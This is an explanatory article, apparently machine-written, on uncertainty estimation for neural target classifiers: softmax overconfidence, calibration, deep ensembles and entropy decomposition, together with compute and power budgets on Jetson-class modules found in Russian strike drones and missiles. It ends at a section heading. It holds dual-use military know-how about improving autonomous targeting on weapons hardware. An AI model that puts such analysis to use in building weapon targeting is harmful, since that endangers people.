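# Deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian uncertainty on embedded targeting hardware

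## What does a target classifier's confidence figure leave out?

Automatic target recognition software detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or tanker. It can run at a ground station, aboard a drone, or in a seeker, which is the sensor and processor a weapon uses to find and follow a target. Modern versions use a neural network that attaches a confidence figure between 0 and 1 to each label. People naturally read 0.97 as a 97% chance that the label is right. That can be roughly accurate when the incoming images resemble the training images, but it can be badly wrong in new weather, at a new viewing angle or for an object that belongs to none of the known classes, because the figure doesn't necessarily fall in those cases.

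Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and single-pass imitations of ensembles are methods for producing a better confidence figure. They estimate predictive uncertainty, which is a model's total uncertainty about its output for one input. Most also try to separate uncertainty caused by a poor image from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. They all need some extra memory, time or energy compared with a plain network, which matters on a small airborne computer.

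### From image to confidence figure

A network turns an image into class scores by passing the pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and training consists of adjusting those weights, often millions of them, until the final scores favour the right class on the training images. One run of an input through the network is a forward pass. It ends with one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive figures that sum to one:

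$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and bus become about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001, and the system reports "tank, 0.997".

Scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same three figures, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image that fits every class badly, but "tank" least badly, can therefore be classified as a tank with near certainty. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score over the known classes, one of which always ranks highest.

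They trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft variants, kept 50 other variants as unknowns, and accepted a label only if its softmax confidence cleared a threshold. The threshold was strict enough to reject nearly half of the known aircraft. Even so, of the unknown aircraft that scored 0.9 or more, it accepted 87% as known variants. The share was only 48% with a weaker image encoder, which recognised far fewer of the known aircraft.

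*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that networks built from rectified linear units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero) produce arbitrarily high confidence far enough from the training data. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, so along a straight line leading away from the data, the class scores eventually grow in proportion to distance. The gaps between the scores grow too, which pushes the largest softmax output toward one.

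Softmax confidence still has some value on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the far-away inputs in this kind of proof amount to magnified training examples, which a camera does not encounter. A deep network filters its input for features that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar picture often excites those features only weakly or in odd combinations, which lowers the confidence. How often this happens seems to depend on which objects are unknown, and those fielding a system cannot choose them. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. When they trained on five of the vehicles, the highest softmax figure separated the other five quite well. When they swapped the two groups,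 the separation was poor.

### Shift, calibration and AUROC

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for instance, when a classifier trained on clear-weather video is used in fog, or when the operator fits a new camera. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, such as a vehicle that belongs to none of the classifier's classes.

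Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a change of scene reduces the accuracy of radar recognition for 40 civilian vehicle types. A network trained on two simple terrains, sandstone and bare soil, reached 96.8% accuracy on fresh images from those terrains but 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and woodland, partly because it had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network trained on what was left still scored 75.6% on the old terrains and 6.9% on the new ones. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy on the new terrains to only 30.8%.

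Shaya also varied the radar's viewing angle and found that accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees between the test angle and the nearest training angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on vehicles with no training images at the test angle was 22.4%, but it dropped to 9.0% when most other vehicles had such images. The network mostly mislabeled the vehicles that lacked them as the better-covered ones.

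A fall in accuracy would be tolerable if the confidence figure fell with it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of all the objects that a calibrated classifier labels "truck" at 0.8, about 80% are trucks; if a new camera brings that down to 60% while the figure stays at 0.8, the classifier has become overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) brought into wide use for neural networks. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in it:

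$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 vehicles in light fog. Sixty labels have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them, or 80%, are right. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 of them, or 65%, are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A reader can't tell from the ECE alone that all of the calibration error comes from the confident labels.

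Good calibration on clean test images gives little assurance of good calibration in bad conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers to 16 fixed image encoders and added simulated cloud to overhead images. On two sets of colour images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.02 without cloud. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.25 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs and 0.44 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery. At the worst cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, and a rule meant to withhold low-confidence answers withheld almost none, because the wrong answers had high confidence.

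Some classifiers are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation image classifiers tend to be underconfident on everyday photographs and that, unlike older networks, they stay well calibrated when the images are degraded. The cloud results show the opposite for overhead imagery. A newer network may therefore help, but someone has to measure its calibration on the sensor in question.

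Even perfect calibration has two limits. First, recalibration corrects the confidence figure but not the label. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that on street scenes with added fog, remapping a detector's scores improved their calibration, but the detector still placed objects less accurately. Second, calibration is a property of averages, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, so a classifier can be well calibrated without distinguishing one image from another. If 70% of the vehicles on a road are trucks, a program that answers "truck, 0.7" to every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

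The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the standard measure of how well an uncertainty score ranks the images that deserve distrust above the rest. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar (or misclassified) image gets a higher score than a random familiar (or correctly classified) one. For example, if the AUROC for an unknown vehicle is 0.8, and we randomly pair pictures of that vehicle with pictures of known types, the unknown vehicle gets the higher uncertainty in 80% of pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for the familiar or correctly classified images.

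Values below 0.5 do occur. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six pretrained networks on two sets of radar ship images. They removed one ship type at a time from training and then treated it as unknown. With tankers as the unknown type in the sharper of the two sets, softmax uncertainty reached an AUROC of only 0.425 with the best of the six networks, so unknown tankers tended to get more confident labels than familiar ships. With fishing boats as the unknown type in the other set, the best value was 0.750. A different score, the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of each known class, reached 0.879 for those same tankers with the best network. The features held enough information to flag the tankers, and the softmax figure had discarded it. (On tankers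 in the coarser set the same distance score did no better than guessing, so it is no general cure.)

An AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) uses it to grade the rejection of unknown target classes. But a fielded system needs a threshold, and individual failures can still occur when the AUROC is good. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows that when a network trained on handwritten digits is given pictures of clothing, its uncertainty rises overall, but some garments get very low uncertainty and some digits get high uncertainty.

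### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training delivers one setting of the weights. Many other settings would have fitted the same training images about as well, and they need not agree on an image from outside the training data. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them in play and weights each by how plausible it is. The posterior, written $p(w \mid D)$, is the probability distribution over the network's weights $w$ once the training data $D$ are taken into account. The prediction for a new image $x$ is then an average:

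$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The Bayesian probability of class $y$ is a sum over every possible setting of the network's weights. Each term is the probability that a network with those weights gives to $y$, multiplied by the plausibility of that setting. The resulting average looks like the prediction of any one plausible network when those networks agree, and spreads out over several classes when they disagree.

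Nobody can compute this integral for a real network, because it runs over as many dimensions as there are weights. Every method discussed here replaces it with something cheaper, either a few samples or a formula. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout use samples: they run $N$ networks or partial networks, called members, and average the outputs,

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, w_n).$$

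Laplace approximations and Gaussian propagation assume bell-shaped distributions, so that a formula can do some or all of the work of repeated passes.

### Telling ambiguity from disagreement

The average by itself is still only a set of class probabilities. The members' separate outputs contain more, and the usual way to extract it starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

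$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits for (1, 0) to 1 bit for (0.5, 0.5). For $N$ members with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and average $\bar p$, the split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Total entropy measures predictive uncertainty. Expected entropy, the average spread within each member's prediction, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input and which more training data would not remove. Subtracting expected entropy from total entropy gives mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree. Mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more or better training data could reduce.

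Take four members and two classes, tank and truck.

| Members' outputs (tank, truck) | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two give (0.95, 0.05), two give (0.05, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit |
| All four give (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 bit | 0.29 bit | 0 |

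The top two rows have the same average and the same total, so an operator who sees only the averaged confidence sees 0.5 both times. When every member gives (0.5, 0.5), the likely problem is that the object is too small, too blurred or half hidden in the picture, and a closer look or another sensor might settle what it is. When two members give high confidence to a tank and two give equally high confidence to a truck, the picture had enough detail for each to give a confident answer, but the training data did not determine which answer is right. That pattern suggests an object outside the known classes or a scene unlike the training scenes, and a second picture from the same angle may only repeat the split. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) advise taking a new picture when the object is not visible and asking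 a human when it is visible but unfamiliar.

A system that carried only one of those four disagreeing networks would show 0.95 for tank or 0.95 for truck, depending on the network. Mutual information measures disagreement between ensemble members, so with a single member it is always zero. That disagreement is the main thing a plain confidence figure leaves out, and recalibrating one network's outputs cannot recover it.

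The bottom row shows a limit of using disagreement to detect errors. When all four members give (0.95, 0.05), the numbers are the same whether the members are right or share a mistake. If they all learned to recognise the sandstone behind the vehicle, as Shaya's networks partly did, they could well agree on a wrong answer.

### The dispute over separating the two kinds

The split is mathematically exact, but researchers dispute whether expected entropy tracks ambiguity and whether mutual information tracks missing knowledge.

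One objection follows from the table. Total entropy for two classes cannot exceed 1 bit, so mutual information must be zero if every member gives (0.5, 0.5). An unfamiliar object that produces this output from every member will register as pure ambiguity, and the operator will take another picture even though no picture would help the network identify the object.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) raise the empirical objection in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied the split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For every method, the two estimates' rankings of the images had a correlation of 0.78 or higher, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they put that part at no more than 0.45. On this evidence, the two estimates largely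 measured the same thing.

de Jong and colleagues dispute the test. If ambiguous images really are also the poorly learned ones, two accurate estimates ought to correlate. They preferred to change one cause at a time. Training on smaller portions of the data adds epistemic uncertainty, while scrambling some of the training labels adds aleatoric uncertainty, and in each case they checked which estimate moved along with the loss of accuracy. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information came out very well. It followed the shortage of data closely and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of scrambled labels. Expected entropy did not come out well. It followed label noise, as it should, but its correlation with the effect of data shortage was 0.947 in absolute size, when it should have been near zero.

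That is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants a signal of unfamiliarity, but two limitations weigh against relying on it in a targeting system. First, the results are for whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues note that they do not guarantee a correct split for any individual image, which is what an operator sees. Second, the good result depended on training from scratch. When they took three networks with the same ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuned them on a smaller image set, mutual information shrank and its correlation with label noise rose to 0.985, so the separation was almost entirely lost. Pretrained networks are common in this field (Shaya, and Awais and colleagues, both used them), so this loss of separation may well be typical.

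The number of ensemble members also limits which values the two estimates can take. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that some combinations of expected entropy and mutual information cannot occur with a finite number of members. The forbidden region covers expected entropies up to $1/N$ bits for $N$ members, or 0.25 bit for four. Close to zero, where all members are confident of the same class, expected entropy has to be the larger of the two. Suppose three members give (1, 0) and the fourth gives (0.9, 0.1). Only the fourth member is uncertain, but the formula assigns 0.12 bit to ambiguity and 0.05 bit to disagreement. Small samples also bias mutual information downwards on average. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. Expected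 entropy was stable with few samples, while mutual information needed many more before it reliably flagged pictures of clothing.

In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, the share of total uncertainty that the formula assigned to disagreement fell as networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and expected entropy often detected held-out classes better than mutual information did. Embedded hardware favours small networks, which makes mutual information more useful, but it also favours ensembles with few members, which makes it less useful. It therefore seems safer to treat mutual information as another score whose AUROC needs checking on the sensor and targets at hand than as a diagnosis of why a particular image is uncertain.

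## How much computing do drones, missiles and seekers have to spare?

Measuring disagreement requires running several networks, or one network several times, on every image. A data centre can easily handle the extra computation, but a drone or missile usually has one small computer that also runs other tasks. Outsiders know about these computers mostly from captured weapons, manufacturers' specification sheets and occasional accounts from developers.

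### Computers found in weapons

The best-documented hardware is the Jetson Orin, a family of small computer modules that the American chipmaker NVIDIA sells for robots and cameras. Each module has ordinary processor cores, memory and a graphics processor, which does most of a neural network's arithmetic. The smaller modules measure about 7 by 4.5 centimetres.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module in the V2U, a Russian strike drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. The module was inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203, according to the agency's description quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). On 12 August 2026 the agency reported a Jetson in the S-71 Monochrome, an air-launched cruise missile (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer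 found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) lists four Russian weapon families with the module: the V2U, the Monochrome, a variant of the Shahed drone, and the Molniya, a cheap drone that Russia builds in large numbers.

Western companies also build on Jetson boards. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* names Helsing and Skydio among them. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reported in September on a Swedish drone that uses an Orin Nano, from the smallest and least powerful branch of the family.

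Finding a module in a drone doesn't show what it was used for. Ukrainian intelligence says only that the Orin in the Monochrome "may indicate" the use of AI, and doesn't name the Orin variant. Such a computer could be used for navigation. The V2U presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. There is stronger evidence that the Molniya's module was used for targeting. DroneXL reports that after a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators recovered an unencrypted module and could read the code that specified which objects the drone should attack.

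NVIDIA publishes specifications for the current modules, and NVIDIA (2026) has announced a successor to the Orin Nano for the first half of 2027.

| Module | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak rate, trillion operations a second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 51 GB/s | 34 | 7–25 W |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 67 | 7–25 W |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 157 | 10–40 W |
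| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 275 | 15–60 W |
| Orin Nano 2 (2027) | 8 GB | higher than Orin Nano; no figure given | 78 | no range given |

The peak rates are best-case figures. In its developer material, NVIDIA calls them "sparse TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which assumes a network with many zero weights, arranged so that the chip can skip them. An ordinary network gets about half the peak rate at most, and in practice much less. A network with 10 million weights might need 30 billion operations per image, which would take under half a millisecond at 67 trillion operations per second. Real passes take many times longer because the arithmetic units are idle while data arrive from memory, and because many layers are too small to use all the units.

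Peak rate is a poor guide to how fast a module runs neural networks. The Orin Nano 2's peak rate is only 16% higher than the Orin Nano 8GB's, yet NVIDIA promises twice the speed on neural networks, which it attributes to better matrix-arithmetic units and higher memory bandwidth.

This is a large change from a few years ago. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the computers in captured Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones as too weak to run most AI models. New commercial hardware now reaches weapons fairly quickly. The module in the Monochrome dates from March 2025, according to DroneXL, so it went from factory to captured missile in 17 months or less. At that pace, the Orin Nano 2 could appear in weapons by late 2028.

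### Older chips, and what is not public about seekers

Many missiles depend on other kinds of chip, such as the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Engineers like FPGAs for sensor data because they can process a steady stream with predictable timing. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Missile Kh-101* (2024) lists an FPGA made in 2009 by the American firm Xilinx among the parts of a Russian cruise missile, and the agency's companion entry, *Kh-101 Missile* (2024), places the same type of chip in the missile's flight-control computer. TechRadar's *AMD FPGA and Micron memory found in Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile* reports, from a Ukrainian list of 140 components, that the newer Iskander-1000 also contains an FPGA.

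An FPGA can run a neural network, but engineers have to lay the network out as circuits, and the chip has little memory of its own. To run an ensemble, they must either fit more copies of the circuit on the chip or send each image through one copy several times with different weights. Nothing in the component lists suggests that the FPGAs in these missiles run neural networks, and the one from 2009 predates the modern use of neural networks to recognise objects.

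A microcontroller is an even smaller computer, complete on a single chip, and is typically used to read a sensor or move a control fin. It has tens of kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory, at most a thousandth of an Orin Nano's.

Missile seekers are the hardest case for outsiders to judge, and a claim that a particular missile has or lacks room for an ensemble is very hard to check. The August 2026 announcement mentions components from the active homing seeker of the Kinzhal missile, and from a radar-detecting seeker that Russia has begun fitting to Geran-2 drones, but gives no memory size, arithmetic rate or software for either. Teardowns sometimes supply such details, but late. Hackaday's *Teardown of FGM-148 Javelin Missile's Guidance Computer* (2023) describes a hobbyist's look inside an American anti-tank missile, where two circuit boards process the infrared sensor's data and steer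 the fins. That design dates from 1989, so it is little help in guessing what a current seeker can do.

None of these accounts shows a fielded weapon using a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation or a single-pass imitation of an ensemble.

### What uses up a small computer

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the developer Scaleout, describes the Swedish drone's workload. The system runs YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest version of a widely used object detector, on a Jetson Orin Nano. The camera delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. Scaleout aimed for a latency (the time from receiving an input to producing an output) of 30 ms or less, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 0.6 metres in that time, and the delay adds to the error in the target's estimated position. In arctic trials the latency stayed at about 30 ms.

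One very small network and the processing around it therefore took up nearly the whole interval between frames. Running all of that work five times would take 150 ms, during which the drone would travel 3 metres. A five-member ensemble would probably take less time than that, since some of the 30 ms presumably goes on preparing the image, which needs to be done only once. But even a second member would probably have pushed the system past its target.

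The drone also uses its onboard computer to estimate where each object is, rank the objects, navigate to an object's last known position after losing sight of it, and run a steering loop 30 to 50 times a second. These jobs need far less arithmetic than the detector, but they have to run on time. Miller and Lohn list the sharing of computing resources among the constraints on onboard AI, both for ordinary programs and for applications that use several AI models on one device. An ensemble also uses several models, with the added difficulty that no answer is ready until every member has finished.

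Memory is limited in both size and bandwidth. It has to be large enough to hold the weights, the intermediate results of each pass, recent camera frames, the operating system and any other running software. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share the same memory.

Bandwidth is the rate at which data move between memory and the arithmetic units. It matters more on a drone than in a data centre because live video usually has to be processed one frame at a time, so the chip fetches every weight again for each frame. A server that classifies 64 stored images together, in one batch, can fetch each weight once and use it on all 64. At 102 GB/s, fetching 10 MB of weights takes about 0.1 ms, which is negligible, but the intermediate results that each layer writes out and the next reads back often add up to more than 10 MB. With larger networks, or with a video encoder using the same memory, waiting for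 data can become a large part of the latency.

Heat also limits computing. Almost all the power a chip draws becomes heat, and a sealed weapon or a rugged military case may have no fan. UST Media quotes Brian Russell of Systel, which makes a hardened computer around the AGX Orin, on the "severe trade-offs and challenges" of such designs, including heat removal. Chips slow down when they get too hot, to prevent damage. An ensemble that just meets its deadline in the laboratory could therefore miss it on a hot day, so a latency figure means little without the power setting and the temperature. Cooling also adds weight, and Miller and Lohn note that packaging can make a chip ten times heavier.

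Battery power is often the least of these problems on larger drones, because the motors draw far more than the computer. It matters more on very small drones. More powerful chips also need bigger batteries, which the motors have to lift.

Because of these limits, designers mostly choose smaller networks, which are less accurate. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, an earlier detector in the same family. The smallest is one twenty-fifth the size and needs one sixtieth of the calculations, so it can run on low-power chips that a small drone can carry. Its mean average precision, a standard score for finding, placing and labelling objects, was 38.7%, compared with about 57% for the largest. It also made more errors and gave lower confidence scores on a street photograph they used as an illustration.

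A designer with time to spare for five passes of a small network could use it for an ensemble of five such networks or for one network that needs five times the arithmetic. The larger network would probably recognise more objects correctly, while the ensemble would add a measure of how much its members disagree. A fair test should therefore compare the ensemble with the best single network that fits on the same computer, as well as with one of its own members.

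Miller and Lohn judged in 2023 that no open-source detector was accurate or robust enough for automatic targeting, even after further training on suitable images. They also expected some users to tolerate lower performance, and the V2U and the Molniya seem to confirm this.

### Five kinds of cost

Claims that an uncertainty method is "cheap" or "lightweight" often refer to one cost and leave out the others. Five need separate accounts.

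The trained network's stored weights take up space equal to the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Working memory is the space for intermediate results during a pass. Energy per frame is the power the computer draws multiplied by the time it spends on the frame. Training compute is the computing needed to produce the weights, which happens on the ground.

For an ensemble of $N$ separate networks of equal size, the costs grow as follows.

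| Cost | $N$ members in sequence | $N$ members in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | $N$ times | $N$ times |
| Working memory | about the same as one | up to $N$ times |
| Latency | $N$ times | between 1 and $N$ times |
| Energy per frame | $N$ times | about $N$ times, sometimes less |
| Training cost | $N$ times | $N$ times |

Running ensemble members one after another barely increases working memory, because each member can overwrite the previous one's intermediate results. Only the class probabilities, a handful of numbers per member, must be kept. When members run in parallel, each needs its own working memory.

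Running several ensemble members in parallel takes little longer than running one if each network is small enough to use only a fraction of the chip's arithmetic units, but it saves no time if one network already keeps the chip fully busy. Putting each member on a separate chip would bring the latency back to that of one member, but would add weight and use more power.

Running the computations in parallel saves little energy, because the chip performs the same multiplications either way. It can save some because a chip draws power just by being on, and finishing sooner means drawing that power for less time.

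Training doesn't use the flight computer, but it recurs. Scaleout describes ground stations that retrain the detector on recent observations and send updated versions to the drones. With a five-member ensemble, each update would mean training five networks and transmitting five sets of weights. The size of the update also matters if the radio link is poor.

The uncertainty methods differ mainly in which of the five resource demands they reduce. Some store a single set of weights but still need many passes, while others need only one pass but much more computation during training.

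### A worked budget

A hypothetical detector has 10 million weights, each quantised, meaning stored in one byte instead of the usual four. A pass takes 12 ms on a module drawing 15 W, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second.

| Cost | One network | Five in sequence | Available on an 8 GB module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 10 MB | 50 MB | 8,000 MB, shared |
| Latency | 12 ms | 60 ms | 33 ms a frame, shared |
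| Energy per frame | 0.18 J | 0.9 J | 0.5 J at 15 W |

The energy figures are 15 W × 0.012 s for one member and 15 W × 0.060 s for five. On a Jetson-class module, time limits the number of members long before memory does. Five members use well under 1% of the memory but take nearly twice the time between frames. Two would take 24 ms, leaving 9 ms for everything else, while three would take 36 ms and miss the deadline. Memory alone would allow hundreds of members, even if other programs used half of it.

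The system could instead run the ensemble on every second frame, which allows 67 ms, just enough for all five members. It would then get 15 results a second instead of 30, and the ensemble would use nearly all of the computer's time.

Running the five ensemble members in parallel might help. Suppose one pass keeps only 40% of the graphics processor busy. Five passes then amount to two full loads, so with perfect scheduling they would take 24 ms, which is short enough for 30 frames a second. But at that rate and 0.9 J a frame, the module would need 27 W, and the Orin Nano's highest setting is 25 W. Running the members in parallel would therefore work only if it also reduced the energy each one uses.

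Running five networks instead of one has a modest effect on a drone's battery. A single network at 30 frames a second averages 5.4 W, if the chip draws almost nothing between frames. Running five members in sequence keeps the chip at 15 W continuously. On a drone whose motors draw 150 W, the extra 10 W or so would shorten the flight by about 6%.

If the Orin Nano 2 really halves the time per pass, five ensemble members run in sequence would take 30 ms and fit into one frame interval with 3 ms to spare. But a designer could instead use the time saved for a bigger detector or a higher-resolution image, which would leave too little time for the ensemble.

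On a microcontroller, memory runs out before time does. A 10 MB network does not fit into a few megabytes, so the designer has to start with a much smaller one. Suppose it has 300,000 weights (0.3 MB), takes 50 ms per pass and has to classify two small images a second, on a chip with 1 MB free for weights. The chip could run ten ensemble members in the time available but can store only three. A method that stores one set of weights and reuses it for every pass would remove that limit, but it would not help with the Jetson's shortage of time.

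## How do deep ensembles work, and why are they the usual standard?

The separately trained networks in the Jetson budget would form a deep ensemble, the method researchers usually compare others against. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it the "de facto gold standard" because it consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks. They add that its lead narrows once individual members are well calibrated. Much of its appeal is that it requires only more training runs, not a new kind of network.

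### The procedure

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. For a classifier, the method works as follows.

1. Take an ordinary network and a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities. The standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. On average, a network does best on this loss by outputting the true class frequencies, so exaggerated confidence costs it something.
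2. Make several copies and give each one different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train every copy separately on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order each time.
4. In use, run each image through all the members and average their class probabilities.
5. Compare the members' separate outputs, and treat large differences as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

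For the last step, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up how far each member's probabilities lie from the ensemble's average. This sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members, so both measures rank images in the same order.

Older ensemble methods usually gave each member a different random resample of the training data. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks generally do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. They also tried training on slightly altered copies of the inputs, which helped on some datasets but was not essential.

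The method also works for quantities such as the range to a target. Each member outputs an estimate and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the estimates. If one member puts a vehicle at 100 metres and another at 110, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the combined estimate is 105 metres with a standard deviation of about 5.4 metres, mostly because the two estimates differ.

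### Matching boxes across detectors

Averaging is simple when every member outputs one set of probabilities for the whole image. But a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, and five detectors may return lists of different lengths. The software has to match boxes that refer to the same object before it can average their outputs.

The software usually decides whether two boxes mark the same object by how much they overlap. Intersection over union measures this as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 10 pixels square, one shifted 2 pixels sideways from the other, share 80 pixels and cover 120, which gives 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as the same object.

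*How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (Akola and Franchi, 2023) compares rules for merging the matched boxes from three detectors. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others, while weighted boxes fusion averages them, giving confident boxes more weight. In one comparison, both rules raised average precision from 0.749 for a single detector to 0.773. But expected calibration error was 0.147 for the single detector, 0.121 with fusion and 0.176 with suppression, probably because suppression always reports the most confident member's score, which makes the ensemble more overconfident than its members.

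A designer also has to decide how to count a missing box. If only one of five detectors finds a truck and the software averages only the boxes that exist, the result looks unanimous, although the other four detected nothing there. It is therefore hard to interpret the confidence figures of a detector that "uses an ensemble" without knowing the merging rule.

### Why random starting weights are enough

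Networks with the same design and training data can make different predictions because training can settle on different weights. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. The map has many valleys of similar depth, and the starting point largely determines which one the network ends up in.

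Two very different sets of weights can still give the same classifier, because swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from a single training run gave similar predictions even late in training, while networks with different starting weights reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Varying the image order also made the predictions differ somewhat, but less than varying the starting weights.

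They then tested the networks on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. On their measure of disagreement, independently trained networks scored 0.384 and snapshots from one run scored 0.153. Networks made by randomly perturbing one trained solution scored between 0.034 and 0.155, depending on the kind of perturbation. These perturbed networks stay in one valley of the loss landscape, where networks tend to give similar answers.

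This is a problem for ensembles that share part of their training to save compute. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of a run and then split into separate copies. By their fitted curve, copies that split halfway through lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models show, and copies that split with a tenth of the run left lose about 82%. The same effect may explain why de Jong and colleagues saw mutual information shrink when they fine-tuned three networks from the same pretraining. It also calls for caution with designs that need less compute, such as the last-layer ensembles that Klein (2025) studied for embedded use in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*.

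Training ensemble members to disagree doesn't seem to help much. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similar predictions, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained.

### Shared errors and the value of another member

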